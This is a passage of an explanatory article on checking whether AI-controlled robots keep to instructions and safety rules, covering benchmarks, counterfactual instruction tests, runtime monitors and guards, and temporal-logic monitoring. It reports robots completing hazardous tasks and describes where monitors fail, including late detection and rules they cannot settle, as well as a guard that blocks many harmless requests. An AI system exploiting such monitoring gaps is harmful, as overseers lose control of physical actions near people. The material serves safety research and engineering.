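# How to check that AI-controlled robots follow their instructions and rules

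## What it means for a robot to comply, and what a checker can see

Compliance checking for AI-controlled robots means finding out whether a robot did what a person told it to do and kept to its rules while doing it. Engineers write a conventional factory robot's program line by line, and other engineers can read it. Many newer robots instead pass a spoken or typed request to a neural network whose behaviour comes from training on text, images and recorded movements. No one can tell from the network's parameters whether the robot will keep metal out of a microwave. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that this opacity makes it impractical to prove a language-model component correct before deployment, so supervision has to focus on its observable behaviour. Most of the research on how to do that dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it used simulators.

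An *instruction* is what a user tells the robot to do in one task. A *standing rule* is a constraint that holds across tasks and may come from a designer, an operator or the law. *Compliance* means doing what the user asked, in the way the user asked, without breaking a standing rule.

Take a kitchen robot whose user says "heat the soup". Three standing rules apply to it:

- no metal in a running microwave;
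- turn the stove off within two steps of turning it on;
- stay at least 0.5 m from people.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the stove rule as a condition on cooking a potato in its collection of 750 simulated household tasks. The stove rule concerns order and time, so a checker cannot tell from a single snapshot of the kitchen whether the robot kept it. The microwave rule concerns the state of the kitchen at one moment, and the distance rule sets a threshold on a measured quantity. The instruction lets the robot choose between the microwave and the stove, so the rules that matter on a given day depend on what it chooses.

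### Two designs and what each exposes

A *planner* is a language model that turns an instruction into a sequence of named actions, which a separate controller carries out. In Yin and colleagues' setup, the model chooses from 17 actions. The controller translates each one into simulator commands after checking, for example, that the object is within reach. A person or a program can read the plan. *Dream-VL & Dream-VLA* (2025) gives the plan for putting a hardback on a shelf as two entries, "navigate-to" with the shelf as its target and "place-on" with the book. A soup plan in the same style might have four entries: put the pot on the burner, turn the burner on, wait until the soup is hot, turn the burner off. Before the robot moves, a short program could search that list for a "turn on" with no "turn off" in the next two entries.

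A plan that includes turning the burner off is weak evidence that the burner is off, because the robot may be unable to carry out every step. When Yin and colleagues tested nine planner designs on detailed hazardous tasks, the simulated robot could execute between 30% and 89% of the planned steps, depending on the design.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes it as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, x), the probability distribution over the action aₜ given the observations o up to time t and the instruction x. In that paper's experiments, an action is seven numbers: three set the gripper's target position, three set its rotation, and one sets whether it opens or closes. A VLA can also produce a short run of future actions at once (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *How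 VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*). None of these outputs is labelled with a description like "turn off the burner". A cooking example in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reads "move up 22 steps, move left 23 steps", and so on until the gripper closes. A checker has to work out what the robot was doing from its motion and the state of the kitchen.

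The word "step" also means different things in the two designs. For a planner, two steps are two named actions, and one of them can be a long wait. A VLA that issues 20 commands a second takes two steps in a tenth of a second, which is too short to heat soup. Whoever writes the stove rule for a VLA has to restate it in seconds or in recognisable events.

| Standing rule | What a checker must know | What a planner's output contains | What a VLA's output contains |
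|---|---|---|---|
| No metal in a running microwave | The bowl's material; whether the microwave is running | The bowl's name and the "turn on" action, rarely the material | Neither |
| Stove off within two steps | When the burner went on and off | Both actions, by name and in order | Hand movements near a knob |
| At least 0.5 m from people | The distance to the nearest person at every moment | Nothing, since the plan has no coordinates | The gripper's target position, without the person's |

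Some robots combine the designs, with a planner on top and a VLA underneath, and some VLAs write out reasoning before they move. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) finds little interpretability in models that output actions directly, whether high-level or low-level. A readable list of actions does not show why the model chose them.

### Traces, monitors and guards

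A *trace* is the time-ordered sequence of a robot's observations, states and actions. How much it contains depends heavily on whether the robot is simulated or physical. A simulator can report the exact position of every object and every contact between two surfaces. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks traces of simulated manipulation against safety rules, relies on this information. It notes as a limitation that a physical robot would have to get the same facts from its own sensors, through force readings, position tracking and object recognition. The 0.5 m rule is harder to test in simulation, because many simulated kitchens have no people in them.

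A *monitor* is a program, separate from the robot's policy, that reads the trace and gives a verdict. A *guard* is a monitor that can also block, change or replan an action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, makes the same distinction between observing to report and observing to intervene, and notes that the literature calls both "runtime monitoring". Once a guard is running, the trace records the joint behaviour of policy and guard, so a trace with no violations no longer shows that the policy would have kept the rules by itself.

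### Compliance, task success and safety

Robot benchmarks mostly score success at the end of a task. The software tests one or more *predicates*, yes-or-no statements about the world such as "the soup is hot" or "the cabinet is closed". Rasouli and colleagues note that BEHAVIOR-1K, a large simulated household benchmark, scores only the final state of the target objects, so a robot that drops the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points. A kitchen robot that heats the soup and leaves the burner on would also get full marks.

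*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots break a rule while completing a task. It scored the runs of 24 VLA policies on two existing simulated benchmarks, one of tabletop tasks and one of kitchen tasks, against eight kinds of limit. For example, contact force had to stay below 200 newtons, bystander objects could move no more than 5 mm, and a carried object could tilt no more than 15 degrees. A limit applied only where the task did not require breaking it, so the tilt limit did not apply when the task was to slide a bottle into a wine rack. Fifteen tabletop policies had success rates above 90% but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of their runs. In the kitchen, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one limit. The policy with the highest kitchen success rate, 82%, ranked sixth of nine for staying within the limits.

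These percentages depend on where the limits are set. In the kitchen, an average of 46% of successes broke a limit, but that rises to 71% with a force limit of 100 newtons and falls to 26% with a limit of 500. Relaxing the limits on force, displacement, tilt and joint torque together lowers the figure to 19% in the kitchen and 2.4% on the tabletop. The policies were also never given these limits as rules. Fan and colleagues use "safety" to mean staying within the applicable limits, which shows compliance with a checklist but doesn't guarantee that nobody would get hurt. A small pilot on a physical arm found the same kind of event in 4 of 26 successful runs.

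A robot can cause harm by following its instructions. Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements and differ only in whether the result is dangerous. They trained a VLA called π0 on the harmless versions and ran it on a physical arm, 100 times per instruction, with an operator at the emergency stop and a soft mannequin in place of a child. It completed the harmless hand-over to the "baby" in 89% of trials and the hazardous one in 82%. The robot followed its instruction, and its training had given it no rule against doing so. A checker that had only the instruction would have passed it. Compliance protects people only from dangers that the standing rules cover. When the rules do cover a danger, a compliant robot has to decline the instruction or find a permitted way to carry it out.

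A robot that fumbles the pot until time runs out has failed to heat the soup as instructed, but it has broken no standing rule. Failures of this kind are common. Rasouli and colleagues had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of a leading household policy, and failed grasps appeared in more of the tasks than any other error. In the runs that Fan and colleagues scored, the robot broke a limit in 58% of failures and 22% of successes, so 42% of failures involved no breach.

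When a robot fails to carry out a dangerous instruction, it is easy to mistake clumsiness for restraint. Chen and colleagues therefore recorded whether the robot engaged with the task, whether it reached a point just short of irreversible harm, and whether it finished. When the task was to push an object into a power outlet, the policy NORA finished in 34% of runs and the policy VLA-Adapter in 36%, which makes NORA look slightly safer. But NORA reached the point just short of irreversible harm in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter.

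Yin and colleagues used a simple probability model to try to separate inability from caution in planners. Let θ be the share of harmless tasks that an agent completes when it does not refuse, and α the chance that it recognises the danger in a hazardous task it has not refused. If the harmless and hazardous tasks are equally hard, and skill and caution are independent, the agent will complete a share θ(1 − α) of the hazardous tasks. The difference between the two completion rates, θα, then estimates how often the agent could have done the harmful thing but deliberately failed. Refusals and deliberate failures stayed below 23% for every agent, and below the rate of ordinary planning failures. The estimate depends on the tasks being equally hard, because any extra difficulty in the hazardous tasks would be counted as caution. The agents also ran on older models, chiefly GPT-4, which newer ones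 have since overtaken.

Some researchers combine task success and safety into one number. Dantas and colleagues define the *safe success rate* as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly while satisfying the safety property. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) uses the same combination as its training goal, arguing that success and safety need not conflict when there are safe ways to do the task. When Fan and colleagues tested policies on moving an object from a drawer to a counter, however, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. Either the policies all share a flaw or the rule does not fit the task, and a designer cannot tell which from the score alone.

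### When a check happens, and how it can go wrong

Dantas and colleagues sort checks by when they happen. Before execution, while a steel bowl is still on the counter, a checker can reject a plan to put it in the microwave. This check needs the complete plan, but a VLA never produces one, so the checker has only the instruction, the scene and perhaps the next few movements.

A check during execution examines each action just before it runs, or a few steps ahead. It can halt an arm that is closing in on a person. It cannot examine actions the model has not yet generated, so when the burner is turned on, it cannot determine whether the burner will be turned off in time. The check must also react quickly. Fan and colleagues found that excessive contact forces typically lasted a single control step of 0.05 seconds on the tabletop and four steps in the kitchen, with little build-up beforehand.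 Objects that tilted too far typically stayed tilted for more than a second. A guard that takes half a second to react could right a tipping bowl but would be too late to prevent a knock.

After the run, a checker has the whole trace and can tell whether the robot followed the stove rule, if someone recorded the state of the burner. But this check comes too late to prevent a fire.

At each of these moments, a check can raise a *false alarm*, which is a warning or block when nothing was wrong, or allow a *missed violation*, which is a breach the monitor did not report. Chen and colleagues measured both for a guard built from a vision-language model, which read the instruction and the camera image and could make the robot stand still instead of acting. The guard caught every fire hazard but also flagged a third of the harmless fire-related scenarios. For hazards to property, such as throwing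 away a valuable, it raised no false alarms but missed every hazard. Averaged over seven categories of hazard, it caught 77% of the dangerous scenarios and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that a guard with those average rates blocks would be harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests to a kitchen robot are dangerous. The guard would stop about 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. An owner might well switch it off. Yin and colleagues saw the same problem when they had GPT-4 inspect each planned step. It stopped some hazardous tasks, but also a substantial number of safe ones.

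### The kinds of evidence

An experimenter can change the instruction and see whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. A monitor can check the trace against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Learned detectors can pick up signs of coming failure in the robot's data, and some guards combine both methods. Researchers can also examine the model's stated reasons and its internal states. After something has gone wrong, investigators depend on records kept by the robot and the people around it.

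Each of these is evidence of compliance only if it would have been different had the robot not complied. A photograph of steaming soup would look the same with the burner still on, so it is no evidence about the stove rule. A time-stamped log of the burner's state would be different, so it is good evidence about that rule, but it does not record how close the robot came to the person at the sink.

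## Experiments that change the instruction and watch the behaviour

A user tells a kitchen robot to heat the soup, and it does. It may have responded to the words, or only to the sight of a full pot on the stove. An experimenter can find out by leaving the kitchen exactly as it is and giving a different instruction, such as to put the pot in the sink. If the robot still turns on the burner, the instruction did not determine what it did. The experimenter can also keep the instruction and change the scene, for example by moving the pot to the other end of the counter, where the robot's hand should then go. Most of the experiments below test vision-language-action models (VLAs).

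### What success on familiar tasks hides

Robot training data often pairs each scene with a single task, so a network can learn the right movements from the picture alone. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem using conditional mutual information, I(a; ℓ | o), which measures how much the instruction ℓ helps predict the action a when the observation o is already known. If every picture of a pot on the stove comes with a demonstration of heating soup, this quantity is zero, and a network that ignores the instruction makes no more errors in training than one that uses it. Testing the two networks on the same task in the same kitchen won't distinguish them, because both will heat the soup.

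In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA that received only images succeeded in 44.6% of runs, averaged over 24 simulated tasks, while the version that also received instructions succeeded in 47.8%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy instructed to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm made almost the same movement when the experimenters replaced the instruction with a string such as "xxx". When they took the bottle away, the gripper closed on the air where the bottle usually stood.

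### A different request in the same scene

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF to test for this. They started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and kept its scene layouts. For each layout they wrote new instructions that a robot could carry out there but that the demonstrations for that scene rarely or never covered. The 50 resulting tasks fall into four groups:

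- 15 tasks target objects that used to be part of the background;
- 10 ask for a different object from the usual one;
- 10 are longer tasks with new targets;
- 15 involve objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Each policy attempted every task 50 times. Fang and colleagues recorded how often the gripper touched the requested object (which they call the *grounding rate*), how often the robot completed the requested task, and how often it completed the scene's original training task instead. They also ran three of the policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed.

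| Policy | Ordinary tasks, with instruction | Ordinary tasks, no instruction | New request: touched the right object | New request: completed it | New request: did the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | – | – | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

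The last column is the most informative. A robot that fails at a new request may simply lack the skill, but lack of skill doesn't explain why it would competently complete a task nobody asked for. Fang and colleagues confirmed this by removing the object of the old task from one group of scenes. With the same instructions as before, the average grounding rate of three policies rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and their success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the robots could do some of the tasks they had been failing. Many of the remaining failures were probably due to ordinary clumsiness.

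Removing the instruction is a poor substitute for changing it. Without an instruction, π0 lost far more of its success than π0.5 did, yet it was no better than π0.5 at new requests. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, reacted strongly to empty instructions but comparatively little to rephrasings or to the names of absent objects. A drop in success without an instruction may therefore be a reaction to an unusual input as much as to the lost meaning.

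*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the substitution with π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two *world-action models*, which predict future images as well as actions. Every requested object was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots headed for the original target in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5–13.0%. On physical robots, π0.5 completed the original task in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%.

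The same policies were still sensitive to language. On a group of LIBERO tasks that share one scene, Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, and success at the original task fell from at least 97% to 12% or less for all four. An experimenter who checked only whether behaviour changes with the words would have concluded that these policies use their instructions. To test compliance, the experimenter has to specify in advance what behaviour the changed instruction should produce.

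Sometimes the robot's behaviour should stay the same when the wording of an instruction changes. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) compares world-action models on instructions that describe one spatial goal from the viewpoint of different objects. It also reports a weakness in scoring such tasks by their outcome, since the requested relation can become true because the wrong object moved. If a user asks a robot to put the pot to the left of the kettle, and it pushes the kettle to the right instead, the attempt still counts as a success.

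### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *Counterfactual Action Guidance*. At each decision, the robot's software computes two actions. One comes from the VLA with the image and the instruction (a_cond), and the other from a policy that receives only the image (a_uncond). The software then mixes them:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

The difference in brackets estimates how far the instruction moved the action, and ω sets how much to magnify it. Suppose the image alone would send the arm 10 cm to the left, and the instruction reduces that to 6 cm, a shift of 4 cm to the right. With ω = 1, the robot behaves as it did before. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, it moves 4 cm to the left, and with ω = 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, 2 cm to the right. Larger values reduce the influence of the familiar scene, but a value that is too large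 makes the robot's handling less accurate.

The image-only action can come from the same VLA with its instruction left blank, or from a second network that learns without language. On LIBERO-CF, using the blank instruction raised π0.5's success at new requests from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using the second network raised it to 21.7%. The second network also cut the share of runs in which π0.5 did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. With either method, the robot still did the old task more often than the new one it was asked to do. Fang and colleagues note that guidance cannot give the underlying policy a skill it lacks.

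They also tried the method on a physical arm, with ten trials per instruction. In one scene, the demonstrations mostly showed the robot picking up the middle one of three identical cups. Asked for the left cup, π0.5 went for the middle one in eight trials without guidance and seven with it. The method worked better in a scene where the demonstrations placed an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 added the banana anyway in eight trials, and guidance reduced that to three. The apple ended up on the tray in all 20 runs, so a check for that alone would have missed the added bananas.

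The software computes the gap between the two actions throughout a run, but the gap would be hard to interpret as a live measure of compliance. In a kitchen where only one task makes sense, the image and the instruction should lead to the same action, so a small gap is not a sign of disobedience. A large gap is also ambiguous, because the arm can respond to the words by moving to the wrong place.

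### The same instruction in a changed scene

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, showed this by moving the object that the instruction named. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, five of the VLAs almost always went to where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs.

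Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies still went to the location of the scene's original task, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. π0, a variant of π0 and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in the training scene for that object, which they call an *instruction shortcut*. With an instruction shortcut, the instruction does control where the arm goes, but if someone had moved a pot off its burner, the robot would still reach for the burner.

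Jiang and colleagues had found that π0.5 mostly headed for the original target in the same family of tasks. Both shortcuts would produce that result if the original target were in the requested object's usual place, so an experiment can distinguish them only when the original target is somewhere else.

Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 to see how one instruction could have both good and bad effects. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. That number fell to zero when they stopped the instruction from influencing how the network processed the image, and rose to 64 when they instead cut the direct route from the instruction to the action. The route through image processing helps the robot find the object, while the direct route pulls the arm towards the remembered place.

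Counterfactual Action Guidance magnifies the difference between the actions a model produces with the instruction and with a blank one. Blanking the instruction removes both effects, so the method magnifies both. Zhang and colleagues' method strengthens the first effect and suppresses the second. In simulated tests with relocated objects, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, kept the instruction fixed and replaced the whole image. They trained a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". A robot can get the direction of such a movement right without seeing anything, so the image should not affect it. They then measured how often the predicted movement ended on the correct side of its starting point, over 100 cases per condition:

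- 98% with the image that belonged to the instruction;
- 63% with no image;
- 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene;
- 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction.

Guessing would give 50%. The 63% without an image is open to the same objection as the empty instructions, since a network that has always received images may behave oddly without one. The 35% with a conflicting image is stronger evidence, because that image was an ordinary picture from a recorded movement. The arm went the way the picture suggested more often than the way the instruction specified. The probe covers only one small model and one kind of movement. For most household instructions the image *should* affect the action, as it does when someone moves the pot, so an experimenter cannot count every effect of the image as a fault.

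### Doing the task in the way the user asked

Compliance includes how a robot does a task. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish *what-level* instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from *how-level* ones, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They tested five VLAs in simulation, including two designed to follow instructions more robustly.

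In the first setting, Park and colleagues collected 684 failed runs. A vision-language model watched a video of each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, for example that the gripper should move further right before closing. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 identified the actual cause of the failure. The researchers then reran each failure from the same starting point with different additions to the instruction. If a policy used the corrections well, more runs should have succeeded with the correction than on a plain retry, and fewer should have succeeded with a correction whose content was reversed.

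| What changed in the rerun | Failed runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the random seed | 20.9% |
| A correction | 10.2% |
| The correction with its content reversed | 8.2% |
| A neutral sentence asking the robot to do the task as written | 19.7% |

Good advice and its opposite did about equally badly, and both did worse than no advice. The result with the neutral sentence shows that extra text is not harmful in itself. The retry had the advantage of a new random seed, but giving the corrections that seed too raised their rate only to 10.8%.

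In the second setting, another vision-language model checked on the robot every eight steps as it worked. When the model gave guidance only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one percentage point. When it gave guidance at every check, success fell by 13 points for the three general policies and by 17 for the two designed to follow instructions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of that guidance may have been wrong.

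Park and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training data. A typical recorded episode has one instruction throughout, while the robot approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. The network can treat that instruction as a label for the task, because it never has to connect different words with different stages of the movement. To test this idea, they added about 273,000 descriptions of individual segments without changing the recorded movements. They retrained all five policies on these descriptions, along with control versions that received only the original instructions.

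For each failed run, they compared the arm's path under a correction with its path under the reversed correction. The arm moved further in the requested direction in 84% of cases with the retrained policies, compared with 53% for the controls, which is close to chance. Yet corrections rescued slightly fewer failed runs (12.1%) than plain retries did (14.4%). Measuring only success would have missed a large change in how the robots responded to language.

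Park and colleagues also built tasks with a condition that the robot can learn only from the instruction. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies which side is open. In every run where a policy delivered the carrot, the gripper passed over the barrier. In two other tasks, the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, and the retrained policies complied about as often as chance, or less often. Such phrases were rare in the added descriptions, most of which concerned the direction of movement.

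These results all come from one simulated robot doing short pick-and-place tasks. The added descriptions were more detailed and also changed during the episode, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

### Adding alternative instructions to the training data

Glossop and colleagues tackled the same weakness by adding instructions that the robot in a recording could have followed but did not. For example, if a recorded robot drove straight down a path, a vision-language model might propose "turn right at the orange table", along with a simple command such as "turn right". A separate policy, trained only on simple commands, then supplied a matching movement. The resulting data pairs the same picture with several instructions, each leading to a different action.

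Their justification uses a lower bound on the quantity I(a; ℓ | o). With ℓᵃ standing for the simple command, it is

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(ℓᵃ | o) − H(ℓᵃ | ℓ, o)

The first term is the variety of simple commands that occur with a given picture. The second is the uncertainty about the command that remains after reading the full instruction. Proposing many alternatives increases the first term, and giving each alternative its own clear command keeps the second small. Human judges rated about 70% of the new labels correct.

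Glossop and colleagues report a 27% improvement on physical robots. That figure is the gain in task success over an otherwise identical VLA without the alternative instructions, and it does not measure how many instructions the robot followed. They give it for two sets of trials, and their detailed results do not quite match it in either:

- For manipulation among distracting objects, the totals are 35 successes in 60 trials against 19, a gain of 27 percentage points. The task-by-task counts for the improved policy add up to only 32, which would make the gain 22 points.
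- For navigation, the counts add up to 68 successes in 135 trials against 23, a gain of 33 points. In many of these tasks a collision counted as a failure, so the figure partly reflects obstacle avoidance.

The manipulation trials without distracting objects give better evidence that the policy had learned to use language. In those trials, the two policies performed about equally well, with 35 and 32 successes in 60 trials. The policy had a clear advantage only when there were other objects in the scene and the robot had to use the instruction to choose between them.

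### From tested scenes to a particular run

Changing the instruction while holding everything else fixed is the most direct way to show that the instruction causes the behaviour. If the robot repeatedly goes to the sink instead of the stove when the instruction changes from stove to sink, that is good evidence that the instruction causes the behaviour in the scenes tested. A deployed robot receives one instruction at a time, so nobody sees what it would have done with a different one.

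Test results therefore give only a probability that a robot will follow an instruction at home. If a robot follows a changed instruction in all 50 trials, the number per task in LIBERO-CF, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten perfect trials, it could be as high as 26%. Both limits assume that the owner's kitchen resembles the test scenes, but Zhang and colleagues found that moving a single object drastically changed the results.

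A policy can also fail the test and still comply in a given run. For example, a robot that heats soup whenever it sees a pot will comply when its user asks for soup.

None of these experiments varied a standing rule, such as turning the burner off after cooking. A robot might switch correctly between heating the soup and putting the pot in the sink when its instruction changes, but leave the burner on every time. An experimenter could extend the design by running the same task with and without the burner rule, to see whether the rule changes what the robot does. To find out whether the robot turned the burner off on a particular run, someone has to check the trace of that run against the rule.

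## Checking a trace against rules written in logic

A person could check the stove rule by reading a trace and noting when the burner went on and off. A program can do this for every run, even while the robot is working, if the rule has an exact meaning. To make a rule exact, engineers often write it in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which treats a trace as a sequence of states. Each state records which predicates are true at that step, such as "the burner is on", shortened here to *on*. LTL combines predicates using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds four operators for time.

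| Operator | Read as | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p is true at the next step |
| F p | eventually | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

In LTL, the stove rule is

G(on → (X ¬on ∨ X X ¬on))

If the burner is on at any step, it must be off at the next step or the one after, so it can never be on for three steps in a row. A planner that turns the burner on, waits and turns it off follows the rule, because the burner is on after the first two actions and off after the third. Waiting twice before turning it off would break the rule.

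For a VLA, the rule needs a limit in seconds. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) adds time intervals to the operators, so G(on → F[0,120] ¬on) requires the burner to be off again within 120 seconds.

### Why a monitor needs three verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has only the part recorded so far. If the burner has been on for two steps, the robot has not yet broken the stove rule, and it may be about to. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, analyse the usual solution, a variant of LTL called LTL₃. It gives a finite trace one of three verdicts:

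- *satisfied*, if the formula is true however the trace continues;
- *violated*, if the formula is false however the trace continues;
- *inconclusive* in all other cases.

A finite trace that gets the first verdict is called a *good prefix*, and one that gets the second is called a *bad prefix*. Adding more states to either cannot change its verdict.

Amjad and colleagues argue that "inconclusive" is best understood as the absence of a truth value, not a value halfway between true and false. The statement "the burner will be on at some point, or it will be off at some point" must be true, so its verdict is "satisfied" before the robot has done anything, even though each half is still inconclusive. "The burner will be on at some point, or the soup will be hot at some point" also has two inconclusive halves, but is itself inconclusive. A program therefore can't always work out the verdict on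 a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts.

### A monitor for the stove rule

Software can translate an LTL formula into a *monitor automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed set of locations, each with a verdict attached. It reads one state at a time and moves between locations accordingly. The automaton for the stove rule needs four locations, for the burner being off, on for one step, on for two steps, and on for three. Reading "on" moves it one location further, and reading "off" takes it back to the start. Once it reaches the fourth location, it stays there.

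| Step | Burner | Location after reading the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | Off | Inconclusive |
| 2 | on | On for one step | Inconclusive |
| 3 | off | Off | Inconclusive |
| 4 | on | On for one step | Inconclusive |
| 5 | on | On for two steps | Inconclusive |
| 6 | on | On for three steps | Violated |

The monitor stores only its current location, so it uses no more memory after a month than after a minute. None of its locations is labeled "satisfied", because a robot that has followed the rule so far could still leave the burner on later.

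A program can get the same verdicts by *formula progression*, which means rewriting the formula after each state to express what the robot still has to do. After step 4, the burner must be off at step 5 or 6, and the original rule continues to apply. After step 5, the burner must be off at step 6. At step 6 it is on, so the formula reduces to "false". Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that this method agrees with LTL₃ as long as the program can simplify formulas well enough.

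If the recording had stopped after step 5, with the burner on, the final verdict would have been inconclusive. LTL₃ treats every finite trace as the beginning of a longer one, so checking a finished run requires an assumption about what comes after the last entry. If nobody is going to touch the burner, it is reasonable to assume that the last state persists. On that assumption, the five-step run violates the rule, while a run that ended with the burner off could count as having kept it.

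### Which rules a monitor can settle

A monitor can detect a violation of the rule "stays at least 0.5 m from people", but it can never confirm that the robot will always obey the rule, because a breach could still happen later. A single approach to 0.3 m is enough to violate it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) uses the standard term *safety property* for a rule like this, where every trace that violates the rule contains a bad prefix. The stove rule is also a safety property.

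A monitor can confirm "eventually returns to its dock" as soon as the robot docks, but it can't refute it, because a robot that has been away for a week might still return tomorrow. A monitor can neither confirm nor refute "returns to its dock infinitely often", because any finite number of returns could be followed by infinitely many more or by none.

Some rules allow both verdicts. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah, 2019) uses a mission with three drones, in which the leader must reach a destination and stay there until both followers have arrived. The formula for the mission is ¬a U (a U (b ∧ c)), where a means that the leader is at the destination, and b and c mean the same for the two followers. Once the leader arrives, the verdict is "satisfied" if both followers join it and "violated" if it leaves before they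 are both there. If no drone ever arrives, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

Adding a deadline can make a rule refutable. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". No monitor can determine whether this rule holds, because a pending request might still be granted and a new request might never be. If the grant has to come within five time units, a monitor can detect every violation.

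Amara and colleagues also give a test that an engineer can apply to a formula without running anything. The engineer rewrites the formula so that "until" is its only temporal operator, finds every "until" that has no time limit, and counts the negations around each one. A monitor can detect all violations if every count is odd, and all cases in which the rule is satisfied if every count is even.

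| Rule | Rewritten with "until" | Negations around each unlimited "until" | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always far enough away | ¬(true U ¬far) | 1 | Refute it |
| Eventually docks | true U dock | 0 | Confirm it |
| Docks infinitely often | ¬(true U ¬(true U dock)) | 1 and 2 | Neither |

A rule is called *monitorable* if a monitor can reach a verdict on it, but researchers define the word in different ways. Suppose that a robot must start at its dock and return there infinitely often. If it starts somewhere else, the monitor can report a violation immediately. If it starts at the dock, the monitor can never reach a verdict. The rule is monitorable by Dorosty and colleagues' definition, which requires only that some trace lead to a verdict. Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a monitor must detect every violation or every satisfaction, so the rule does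 not qualify. An engineer who reads that a rule is monitorable therefore needs to know which definition the writer used.

Even a monitor that can detect every violation may do so too late. An arm moving quickly towards a person can't stop instantly, so by the time it is 0.5 m away it may be unable to avoid coming closer. Abate and colleagues address this by adding a simpler *backup controller*, which is known to keep the rule when it takes over from certain states. Before each action, their software simulates the main controller's next few inputs to check that they lead back to one of those states without breaking the rule. If they don't, the software carries out the last sequence that passed the check and then hands over to the backup controller. Abate and colleagues prove that this keeps the rule indefinitely, provided the software can predict how the system will respond to its inputs.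 In a kitchen, it would also have to predict how people will move.

### Measuring how close the robot came

LTL gives the same verdict to a robot that stays 0.51 m from a person and one that stays 3 m away. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) refers directly to measured quantities and can give each trace a *robustness score*. A positive score means that the robot kept the rule by that margin, and a negative one means that it broke the rule by that much. The score for a compound rule comes from the scores of its parts:

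- for "distance d is at least 0.5 m" at one moment, the score is d − 0.5;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lowest score among its parts, and "always" the lowest over time;
- "or" takes the highest score among its parts, and "eventually" the highest over time.

The distance rule is G(d ≥ 0.5), so its score is the lowest value of d − 0.5 in the trace. Suppose the robot records distances of 1.40, 0.95, 0.62 and 0.88 m as someone walks past. The values of d − 0.5 are 0.90, 0.45, 0.12 and 0.38 m, so the run's score is the lowest of these, 0.12 m.

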